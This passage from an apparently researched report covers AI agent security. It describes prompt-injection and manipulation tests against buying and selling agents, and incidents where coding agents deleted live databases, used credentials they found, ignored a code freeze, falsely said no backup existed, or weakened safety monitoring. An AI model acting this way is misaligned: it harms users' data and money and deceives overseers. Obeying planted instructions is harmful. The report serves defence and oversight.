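With a limit of 10,000 euros per supplier in any 30 days, the first two orders pass because they total 9,800 euros. The third would bring the total to 14,700, so the system holds it for approval. The total has to include orders that the company hasn't paid for yet. Otherwise the agent could place ten orders before the first payment, and the system would count the earlier ones as zero. A limit per calendar month would be weaker, because the agent could commit 9,800 euros on 31 March and another 9,800 the next day.

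A thief with several supplier records could spread orders among them, so the company also needs a limit on the agent's total commitments. It should count suppliers that share a bank account as one.

### Tests of ordinary competence

An agent can waste money even when nobody deceives it. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which AI agents represented both customers and businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find a suitable business, such as a restaurant with certain dishes and outdoor seating, ask about prices, and pay for the best offer.

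When given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, and longer lists of results made them worse still. When the list grew from three results to a hundred, the value that customers received fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (minimal reasoning), and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses on the list.

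The models also chose the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. In such a market, a supplier gains more from replying quickly than from offering a better price. A company can limit the damage by having its purchasing system block an order until it holds, say, three written offers.

Newer models bargained poorly too. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a follow-up from May 2026, buyer agents negotiated with a seller agent over one product for up to ten rounds. The score measured how much of the possible saving the buyer secured. If the seller would accept 80 euros and the buyer could pay up to 100, a price of 80 would score 1 and a price of 100 would score 0. Almost every negotiation ended in a deal, but all four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored close to zero. In about 90% of tasks, the three newer models bargained diligently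 and still got a poor price. Explicitly instructing GPT-5.4 to fight for the buyer raised its score by 0.12, which would save 2.40 euros in the example above.

A generous budget can also make an agent a worse negotiator. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine older models bargain over real products with different budgets. Buyer agents with high budgets gave in sooner and got smaller discounts than those with low budgets for the same products. Some agents paid more than the retail price, or exceeded their budget despite instructions to reject such deals. A company should therefore give its agent a target below the most the company would pay, and enforce the real maximum in the purchasing system.

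### What a negotiating agent reveals

Keeping a customer's maximum price secret can be hard. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had a buyer's agent discuss headphones with a seller's agent in 720 conversations. In half of them, the buyer's agent knew the customer's maximum price, between $50 and $500, and was told to keep it confidential. In the other half, it had only a description of the customer, such as a consultant who takes long flights. A separate model then read each conversation and estimated the most the customer would pay.

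The agent revealed more about the customer's maximum when it had a description of the customer than when it had a confidential figure. Each extra $100 in the maximum raised the estimate by about $100 with a description, but by only $21 with a confidential figure. Removing every mention of the customer's job and lifestyle from the conversations hardly changed the result for descriptions, because the agent's questions and concerns still reflected whether the customer was a big or small spender.

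The researchers wrote each description to suggest a particular price level, so the experiment shows that a model can recover that suggestion, not that it can tell what a real customer would pay. They also studied consumers rather than organisations. Still, a procurement agent usually knows why its employer needs the goods and how urgently, and a seller could learn a lot from an agent that keeps asking about delivery by Friday.

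The agent may also have read rival bids, which suppliers usually send in confidence. It might reveal one to win a discount or because another bidder asks. A company can prevent this by running a separate session for each supplier, with access only to that supplier's file, and comparing the final offers outside those sessions.

### Tests of manipulation

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions with invented awards, false reviews, scare stories about competitors, and planted instructions, both mild and strong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business, and false awards and reviews also worked on the smaller models. PYMNTS's *The Web Is Gaslighting AI Agents and Nobody Can Tell* warns that attackers can word supplier profiles in the same way.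 A model that resists every hidden command may still accept a false safety certificate, so the company has to check certificates with whoever issued them.

For *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 strange bargaining ploys, such as citing an invented treaty that caps the price of coffee beans. Seller agents facing these ploys accepted a loss in 0.2% of negotiations when they ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% on GPT-5.1 and 17.1% on the small model Qwen3-4B. GPT-5.1 never took a loss in 1,000 negotiations without ploys.

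The researchers compare the 0.5% to a shopping agent that loses money on one transaction in 200. The comparison overstates the danger in ordinary trade, because every opponent in the test was trying to cheat. But a real cheat would reuse the ploys that worked, so the average over 30,000 may understate what a persistent one could achieve. The test also covered sellers, not buyers.

Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes another test of a selling agent. Tenable used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without programming, to build a travel agent that could create, read and update bookings in a SharePoint file of invented customers and card numbers. The agent had strict instructions and refused to list its tools until the researchers presented the question as part of those instructions.

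The researchers then asked for bookings 23 to 25 and received all three customers' card details. Tenable had chosen a function that fetches one booking at a time, but the agent ran it three times, and no software checked whose bookings they were. Next, the researchers told the agent to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, and it did. The agent needed permission to update bookings so that customers could change their dates, but that permission also covered the price.

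Tenable gives no success rate, so the test shows only that this design allowed the fraud. A purchasing department could easily make the same mistake by giving an agent write access to the whole supplier record so that suppliers can update their phone numbers. The agent could then also change their bank details. Tenable recommends restricting write access to particular fields, even if the company has to split its data to do so.

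### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment tested both how competently the agent could trade and how easily people could manipulate it. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, researched products, set prices and wrote to wholesalers. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost.

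Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the second phase of the experiment, in which the agent, Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for its stock, and it had instructions to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius still had no means of payment, so a person checked every purchase, and the experiment can't show what it would have bought on its own.

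Anthropic also appointed a second agent as chief executive to approve Claudius's financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic attributes this to both agents running on the same model and sharing its blind spots. Companies that try to separate duties by giving each step to a different agent may have the same problem.

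Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later date, which US law has banned since 1958, until an employee stepped in. That was a failure of competence, but the manipulation was more worrying. During a vote on the chief executive agent's name, an employee claimed without evidence to speak for a whole department. Claudius believed the claim and ended up announcing that another employee, Mihir, was the actual head of the business. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* later got free goods from the agent by using forged documents, according to Huang and colleagues, and by saying that they needed a PlayStation for marketing.

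### The five-million-dollar story and the public record

Mihir's promotion resembles a widely repeated story about a manufacturer's procurement agent. Over three weeks, an attacker supposedly sent the agent messages presented as clarifications of its spending authority, until it treated any purchase under $500,000 as within that authority, and then placed $5 million in false orders across ten transactions.

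Hughes, in *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Agents*, lists this among documented attacks on production systems but gives no source. The story probably comes from *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026*, an article by the security vendor Stellar Cyber. The article calls it a "real-world example" but names neither the affected company nor any investigator. The amounts are also slightly inconsistent, because ten orders under $500,000 each add up to less than $5 million.

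The article is unreliable in other ways. A copy saved on 1 September 2026 cites reports from October, November and December of that year. It also dates the deepfake fraud at the engineering firm Arup to September 2026, although Eftsure places it in early 2024. Perhaps somebody updated the years in an older text. Hughes's list also includes an attacker who gets an agent to remember a false payment address, which Stellar Cyber had introduced as "a practical scenario". The $5 million story and the article's account of a $3.2 million loss through a procurement agent name no victim or source, so they are best read as scenarios too unless someone identifies a victim.

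Without these stories, there is very little evidence. Public reports don't name any company that lost money because somebody manipulated its procurement agent. The closest to a real case is a finding by the security company Zscaler, reported in SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments*. Zscaler found two live campaigns aimed at AI agents that browse the web. One hid a payment scam in what looked like technical documentation, and the other promoted an imitation of a cryptocurrency platform. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) mentions financial losses, but an AI wrote that summary, and it gives no amount or victim.

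The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that procurement agents are safe, because few can pay on their own yet and companies rarely publicise fraud. Payment fraud itself is common. Eftsure cites a survey in which 76% of American organisations experienced attempted or actual payments fraud in 2025.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

Payment companies want evidence that a buyer authorised an agent's purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses signed mandates for this. Palo Alto Networks' *The Invisible Death of Customer Loyalty* explains that a cart mandate is a digital contract setting out what somebody is buying and for whom. The buyer signs it with a cryptographic key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the text and that nobody has changed it since.

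A signed mandate doesn't show that the buyer read it. In a scenario that Palo Alto Networks wrote with the help of language models, a shopping agent looks for coupons on an attacker's website, where a hidden instruction makes it add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the cart. The checkout screen shows only the total, the agent can explain the increase as taxes and fees, and the buyer approves. The signature is genuine, so the mandate would count against the buyer in a dispute. To prevent this, the screen would have to list every item and recipient, and the agent must not be able to alter that list.

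A validly signed mandate doesn't prove that the employee who signed it had authority to make the purchase, that the price was fair or that the supplier is honest. NHIMG's *What do security teams get wrong about agent-driven purchases* advises establishing who authorised the agent, what it was allowed to do and whether the purchase stayed within those limits.

If the agent buys unsupervised, the company has to sign a mandate in advance that sets the conditions, such as forty chairs at no more than 200 euros each from one of three suppliers. The signature covers those conditions but not the agent's choice within them. Naming the suppliers stops the agent from buying from a fake shop, and the limits on quantity and price cap the loss at 8,000 euros, provided the company's systems accept the mandate only once.

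## What damage do assistants do with valid credentials and no attacker?

In Microsoft's simulated market, purchasing agents wasted money even though nobody had planted an instruction or stolen a key. Coding agents using valid credentials have made more serious mistakes on real systems, including deleting live databases.

Three causes recur in the public accounts, sometimes together. An agent may mistake production, the live system that customers use, for staging or development, the copies that software companies usually keep separate for testing. It may use a credential that it found while working and that nobody gave it for the task. Or it may try to get around a restriction, such as an error message or an order to stop.

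### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest account of its accident is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

On 24 April 2026, Cursor's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in the staging environment. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database's files, at the cloud provider Railway. It searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token permitted the deletion, and the agent's single request to Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds.

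The next morning people came to collect their rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest.

Accounts differ on what kind of key it was. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it an AWS key, which would be a key to Amazon's cloud. Crane, who created it, says it was a Railway token for adding and removing custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. Railway agrees that the key was its own. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes for Railway that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's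 machine with account scope, the broadest of Railway's four access levels.

Crane did not know that a token made for domains could delete a database, and says that customers cannot restrict Railway tokens at all. Abdelwahab answers that customers can limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious. The limits he lists restrict where an ordinary token works but not what it can do there. A token limited to staging could not have deleted the database. But if Crane needed the token for the live service's domains, one limited to production could still have deleted the production volume.

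The backups disappeared along with the database. Smith writes that the agent looked for them and deleted them separately, but in Crane's account one request deleted everything, because Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion extended to the backups and made them look unavailable to the customer, but that Railway also had disaster copies at another site. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says that by Monday 27 April, Crane was reporting that Railway had recovered the data. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than the first headlines suggested, though rental firms had to work without three months of records over a weekend.

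When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it replied, in what Crane calls a confession, that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. That fits the sequence of events, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model composes such an explanation afterwards. The agent also listed a rule from its instructions that it had supposedly broken. As quoted, the rule forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, but a deletion at Railway is not a Git command. Crane adds that PocketOS had written its own safety rules. All these rules were text for the model to take into account, so none of them could block a request.

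A person with the same token could also have deleted the database, and eleven days earlier somebody apparently did much the same. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, a post on Railway's help forum, antjanlaban (2026) reports deleting the wrong one of two volumes, and with it a production database, through the same kind of request. In a second thread by this user, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services.

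People mostly work in that dashboard, but agents tend to send requests directly to Railway's programming interface, which had no such delay. The same permission was therefore more dangerous when an agent used it. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced a week after the accident that direct requests now get the 48-hour delay too. A person would also have been less likely to get that far, because an engineer who lacked a key during a staging task would probably have asked Crane before searching unrelated files for one.

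An agent that finds a credential can do harm without deleting anything. Archit Lohokare, head of AppViewX, which sells management of such credentials, told Smith about an agent asked to create a sample database for testing. It found an SSH key, logged in to a remote server and copied real personal data into a test database that the whole team could read. Lohokare names no company, so nobody can check the story. Developers have long copied real data into test systems for convenience, but they normally know they are doing it.

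### Live data treated as test data

In July 2026 a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to a website's live database and let it run commands and repair problems. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, for the Russian news site SecurityLab. The agent used a standard tool that compares versions of a database's structure. The tool empties and rebuilds a scratch database as it works, but the agent gave it the address of the live database, so the tool emptied that instead.

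The reset affected all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. Two tables were missing afterwards because the tool rebuilt the database from outdated files that did not include them. The site was a personal project, and the developer could restore most of the content from backups and other copies. A person could have made the same mistake by pasting in the wrong address.

Here the agent stopped within minutes and told the developer that it had destroyed the database, though too late to prevent the damage. Abdelwahab argues that a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going. This case shows that not every agent does.

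The best-known earlier case involved Replit, a service that builds applications from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying it out and had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. Fortune (2025) reports that it ran unauthorised commands anyway and wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent's explanation was that it had panicked when the database appeared empty.

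According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit at the time used the same database for previews, tests and production. Lemkin's agent therefore had no separate test copy, and anything it tried on the database ran on the real records. The freeze was only an instruction, like the rules at PocketOS. A contractor with the same access could have run the same command, but would have risked losing the job for ignoring the freeze.

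The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that no automatic backups existed. Both statements were wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data. Had he believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed, which is a good reason to check an agent's account of an accident against the host's records. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such an answer. He also noted that the application was a demonstration, although it contained real data and he lost about 100 hours of work.

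Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". The company began separating development from production databases. It now documents that its agent reads production through a read-only copy, which, unlike an instruction to freeze changes, doesn't depend on the model following it.

### Amazon's Kiro and the argument about access settings

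In mid-December 2025 a customer-facing system at Amazon Web Services (AWS) was down for 13 hours, according to four people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's report. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Kiro had the permissions of the engineer operating it, and nobody else had to approve the change, although AWS normally requires a second person's approval.

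Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the event was brief, affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer enquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer had "a role with broader permissions than expected", and that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before acting. The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage, involving Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident did not affect a customer-facing service, and later that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the incident affected only internal systems.

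In its statement, Amazon denies that AI was to blame but does not deny that Kiro deleted the environment. Gizmodo grants that a person could have made the same error but notes that an AI agent made this one. Amazon also says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, a claim outsiders could check only with the company's internal figures.

Amazon is right about the permissions. An engineer with that role could have deleted the environment, and a narrower role would have stopped both the engineer and Kiro. But an experienced engineer seems unlikely to have chosen to delete it, knowing that customers could not use the service until it was rebuilt. In response, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production, which also supports part of the newspaper's account. The Stack notes that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers an agent's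 access.

### Restrictions as obstacles

The clearest example of an assistant helping someone get around a restriction is NordLayer's Confluence case. The company's MCP connection seemed to block some pages, and an assistant confirmed to an employee that a new API token would open them.

Atlassian, which makes Confluence, documents how such a gap can arise. An administrator can write a policy that blocks AI tools from reading chosen content through Atlassian's MCP server, but Atlassian enforces the policy only when the tool signs in through OAuth, not when it uses an API token. TechRadar's account of the case does not give the company's settings, so this is only a possible explanation.

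The employee could presumably have opened the pages in a browser, since a personal token normally carries its owner's permissions. Copying them into a chatbot by hand would then have had the same result, so the assistant mainly saved effort. But a colleague might have known why the pages were off limits, or at least suspected a reason and asked. An assistant may not be able to tell a deliberate rule from a faulty connection. NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika says that agents do not know a company's rules because nobody trained them there as employees.

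Agents also take much larger actions than the user asked for. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the data security company Cyera, cites a user who told Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position. According to the user's bug report, the agent moved about 1,446 USDT (a currency pegged to the dollar), nearly the whole balance, into another of the user's wallets. The credentials allowed the transfer, so the exchange had no reason to refuse it.

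By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The most prominent was the breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal, which the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists as unauthorised access during a research task. According to AI Central's *The Tireless Threat* (2026), Australia's prime minister confirmed that the agent reached non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. No human attacker was involved, but this was a break-in, unlike the accidents above, because the agent had no legitimate access to those files. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases closer to those accidents, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, according to ABC News.

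According to the AI Incident Database, the investor Matt Shumer said in July 2026 that a GPT-5.6 Sol agent running in a high-autonomy mode of Codex had accidentally deleted most of the files in his home directory. The agent could do this because it had the permissions of his own account on the computer.

### How often does this happen?

Several organisations have tried to count such incidents, and their results differ enormously. Channel Dive, a trade publication, reports an analysis by StackGen, which sells a platform for running software systems. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, catalogues incidents in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. The largest figure comes from the news site Axios, and Marcus (2026) repeats it in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*.

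| Who counted | What they searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| StackGen, in Channel Dive | Almost 180,000 public records | At least nine cases since 2025 of agents wiping data, deleting databases or destroying live systems |
| Halamish and Tokarev | 7,246 public reports, September 2023 to May 2026 | 188 cases of harm with no attacker; 65 cases of deletion or destroyed code |
| METR | Its own tests, public documents and two reports from companies | 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention |
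| Axios, in Marcus | Incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere | Tens of thousands, most with no known harm |

StackGen's nine cases come from 180,000 records of security, privacy and operational incidents in general. StackGen found AI involved in only about one in ten of those records, so the ratio of one case in 20,000 records is not the risk of using an agent. Estimating that risk would require the number of tasks in which an agent had the power to destroy something, which nobody has published.

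Nine is not a reliable total either. Cyera's researchers found seven times as many deletions in a collection about one twenty-fifth the size, partly because they included bug reports from individual users. One such report described an agent that deleted much of a Windows drive during 40 unattended minutes. Channel Dive does not list StackGen's nine cases or explain how a case qualified as documented. Both companies also profit from concern about agents. StackGen's Sanjeev Sharma uses the findings to argue for more guardrails, and Cyera's study recommends the kind of controls data security companies sell.

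Cyera does more to explain its method. A language model cleaned and grouped the records, and people then reviewed them. Some figures disagree, with 65 deletions and 19 cases of financial harm in the text but 69 and 10 in the chart. The researchers found 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a jump from December, which they attribute to companies letting agents act unattended. That may well be part of the cause, but daily use of agents at work more than doubled in about a year in Stack Overflow's survey, so the number of accidents could also have more than doubled with no change in the risk per task. Journalists also took more interest in such accidents after PocketOS.

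METR's catalogue is narrower and includes only agents that knowingly went beyond their task. It would exclude an agent that mistook a live database for a test copy. Of the 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, but this reflects what Anthropic publishes and is little evidence of how its models compare with others. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious incidents.

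The Axios figure of tens of thousands of incidents suggests that the public lists leave out a great many. AI companies can search their own logs, but a customer whose agent deletes the wrong folder is unlikely to report it after restoring the folder from a backup. Many of the incidents may be trivial, though, so the figure doesn't show that serious accidents are common.

In these cases, agents from several companies destroyed live data with valid credentials, and newer models have not ended this. We can't tell from them whether agents do it more often than people, because nobody has counted people's mistakes in the same way. The forum post about the deleted Railway volume would probably have gone unnoticed outside Railway if PocketOS's accident had not followed. A host like Railway could now make the comparison, because every deletion waits 48 hours. It could count the deletions that customers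 cancel, and compare those made in the dashboard with those made through a token.

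## How can the credentials themselves be limited?

The coding agent at PocketOS was able to delete a production database because the token it found allowed it to. A thief with that token could have deleted the database too, so limiting a credential reduces the damage from both accidents and theft.

### What a stolen credential costs

Salesloft sells Drift, an AI chatbot that talks to potential customers on companies' websites. Drift sends the information it collects to other services, such as Salesforce, where companies keep their customer records, so Salesloft held OAuth tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Salesloft also held tokens for services including Slack, Google Workspace and Microsoft Azure.

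McDermott's law firm alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* says that attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to copy data from customers' Salesforce systems. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

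The attackers used valid tokens from Drift, a chatbot that Salesforce customers had approved, so they didn't need to trick the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce. Google analyst Tyler McLellan, quoted in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, said one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The attackers then searched the copied data for Amazon keys and passwords, because people paste credentials into support requests and notes. Google had not yet seen anyone use these to break in.

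On 20 August Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which cancels the old token, but did not mention a theft. On 28 August Google updated its advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), to warn customers that every token connected to Drift might be compromised. A company that followed only Salesloft's advice could have left its other Drift tokens working for those eight days.

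Attackers can now move much faster. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who use ARTEX, an open-source framework of AI agents for security testing, to search GitHub for application secrets. A program that has an application's secret can sign in as that application. In the case mentioned earlier, an attacker's agent got from a GitHub search to a company's Azure Key Vault in five minutes. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* adds that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the service's interface, but about 28 seconds later the agent succeeded with the right version, without a person's help.

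Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. Help Net Security presents the agent as part of an ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft attributes this case to agentic software in general. Whichever software was used, the application's secret still worked after it had become public, and because the application was allowed to read the key store, that one secret exposed others.

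### Five limits and their weaknesses

**Narrow scope** limits what an agent can do with a credential. Ganesan lists an incident in which a malicious issue in a public GitHub repository got an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach. If it had covered only the public repository, the agent could not have read the private ones.

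However, a company can only choose among the scopes that a service offers. GitHub's permission for labelling issues also allows editing them, and Cline's tokens for publishing test versions could also publish production versions. Even a well-chosen scope doesn't prevent misuse of the permitted action, so an agent allowed to pay invoices can still pay a fake one.

**A short lifetime** limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. But in OAuth, a program may also hold a refresh token, which it uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. The Drift attackers stole refresh tokens too, so short-lived access tokens alone would not have stopped them.

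Attackers can also request new tokens. On 17 November 2026, somebody published two versions of Microsoft's agent-framework, a Python toolkit for building agents, containing hidden code that stole credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), the code copied stored secrets and requested new tokens from cloud services in the name of the machine it was running on. The security company StepSecurity could not confirm that any service issued one, but warned that replacing stored secrets does not cancel tokens already issued. Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, told the site that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". He still recommends credentials that expire within an hour, but only in environments that are deleted after each job.

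**Binding** ties a token to a cryptographic key on one machine. The machine signs each request with the key, and the service rejects a token that arrives without a matching signature. OAuth's DPoP extension does this. If a security chip holds the key and never releases it, a thief who copies the token to another computer can't use it there.

Binding a credential to a key on one computer doesn't help when the attack happens on that computer. If an agent follows a planted instruction, its requests come from that computer and carry valid signatures. A malicious program there may also be able to get a signature from the chip that holds the key. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which program requested a signature.

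**A credential broker** keeps the secret away from the agent and can refuse requests that don't fit the task. The GitLost attack showed that a broker doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent.

The broker also becomes a more valuable target because it holds many secrets. Salesloft had collected the tokens of hundreds of companies in much the same way through Drift, which was not a security product, and one stolen token gave access to them all. A broker should therefore hold separate credentials for each customer or team, preferably short-lived, so that someone who breaks into one part does not get everything.

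**A separate agent identity** lets a company cancel the agent's access without locking out the employee. It can also remove the need for a stored secret. According to Datadog's *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret*, Microsoft's agent identities should sign in with certificates or with federated credentials, which rely on the platform running the agent to confirm its identity. Datadog's software raises an alert if an agent identity signs in with a text secret instead.

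As described earlier, employees can exceed their own permissions by acting through the agent. To prevent this, the service has to check the rights of the agent and of the person asking, and allow only what both permit.

### A rough measure of exposure

A credential's exposure is its scope multiplied by its lifetime. If a coding agent's token can write to 40 repositories for 90 days, its exposure is 40 × 90 × 24 = 86,400 repository-hours. A token that can read one repository for 15 minutes has an exposure of 0.25 repository-hours, which is 345,600 times less.

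The measure is useful for comparing two settings for the same job, but it leaves out most of what determines the damage. It counts read and write access alike, although a thief with write access can plant code that remains after the token expires. It also gives equal weight to all repositories. Fifteen minutes of write access to the repository from which a company releases its software counts as 0.25. Ninety days of read access to 40 public documentation projects counts as 86,400, although it exposes nothing that isn't already public.

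If a thief copies the 15-minute token at a random moment, the token has seven and a half minutes left on average. A thief who needs five minutes will have enough time in two cases out of three. If the agent renews its token throughout an eight-hour day, its exposure is 8 repository-hours, and an attacker who controls the agent's machine can use all of them.

A repository can also contain a password for another system. The Drift attackers searched customer records for keys. Before relying on a narrow token, a company should check everything the token can read for other credentials.

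### A delegation chain with shrinking rights

Many agents now pass parts of their work to other agents, called sub-agents. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a web shop test fails. The agent starts a sub-agent to read the logs, and the sub-agent calls a tool that fetches them. The table shows how each step could have fewer rights than the one before.

| Who acts | Rights | How long |
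|---|---|---|
| Developer | Write to 40 repositories, release software, read the customer database | While employed in this role |
| Coding agent | Read the web shop's code and test logs, and propose a change to that code | Until the task ends, at most an hour |
| Sub-agent | Read the test logs | 15 minutes |
| Log tool | Fetch one named log | One request |

In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga defines how rights shrink when one party delegates to another. A party's rights cover certain resources, actions and classes of data. At each delegation, software outside the model grants the recipient only the rights that the delegating party has and the recipient's role normally allows. If a coding agent that can't post to the company chat delegates to a log-reading agent, the log-reading agent can't post either, even if its role normally allows it. The recipient must also follow the bans on combinations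 of actions that apply to the delegating party and to the recipient's role.

Limits on spending and irreversible changes also need to carry over to sub-agents. If a coding agent may make five irreversible changes and has made three, its sub-agent has to start with three already counted. The count should cover the whole session, because otherwise the agent could start ten sub-agents that each make the remaining two changes, much as a buyer can split an order to stay below a limit.

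Muruaga proves that, under these rules, no party in the chain can have more access than the party before it. An attacker who takes over the sub-agent gets only the sub-agent's access. But the proof also holds when every party passes on all its rights, which gives a company no protection. In 99 test chains of two to eight steps, Muruaga's software allowed the 23 requests it should have and refused the other 76.

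The record of the log request should name the developer, the coding agent, the sub-agent and the tool, so that an investigator can tell which agent went wrong and on whose behalf it acted.

### What OAuth and MCP supply

OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020, covers part of this. A program exchanges one token for another that names both the person and the program acting for them. When the work passes through several programs, as in the developer's chain, the token can list each of them. It can also restrict who may act for whom.

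Token exchange provides most of the record of who acted, but it does little to restrict access. The standard requires services to consider only the current actor when they decide on access, and to treat earlier actors as information. A program can request narrower rights, but the standard does not require rights to shrink at every step. Muruaga points out that a token also cannot forbid harmful combinations of permitted actions.

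MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth and include scopes and expiry dates. According to Ganesan, they use bearer tokens by default and don't specify where the program must keep its keys. MCP also has an option for companies that lets the central sign-in service decide which applications an agent may reach. This gives administrators one place to withdraw access, but the decision depends on the employee's sign-in and uses no evidence about the machine the agent runs on. These rules protect only connections that use them, and few of the open-source MCP servers in the analysis cited earlier used them.

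### Tests of newer designs

Researchers have proposed several ways to close these gaps, and have tested them to very different degrees.

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes giving an agent a new set of permissions for each task. The agent gets a permission only if the employee's department is entitled to it, a separate model predicts that the task needs it, and granting it would not give the agent a forbidden combination of permissions, such as reading the database and emailing outsiders. The agent cannot argue for more permissions, because a manipulated agent would invent reasons.

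Noyan had a language model write 600 task requests for a fictional software company with six departments, then label each with the permissions it needed from a list of 15, such as reading the company's code, writing to its chat and sending external email. To check the labels, Noyan labelled 60 of the tasks by hand. Compared with the hand labels, the model had granted 1.3% of the permissions that a task didn't need and withheld 8.1% of those it did. Noyan then reviewed the disagreements and found that half were errors in the hand labels. After this review, the figures were 0.2% and 4.4%.

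Most tasks need several permissions, so with a 4.4% error rate the model chose exactly the right set for only 85% of the 60 tasks. The rest would have started with at least one mistake, usually a missing permission. These figures describe the labels, which Noyan intends as training data. Nobody has yet trained the model that would make the decisions in practice. The same person labelled the sample and judged the disagreements.

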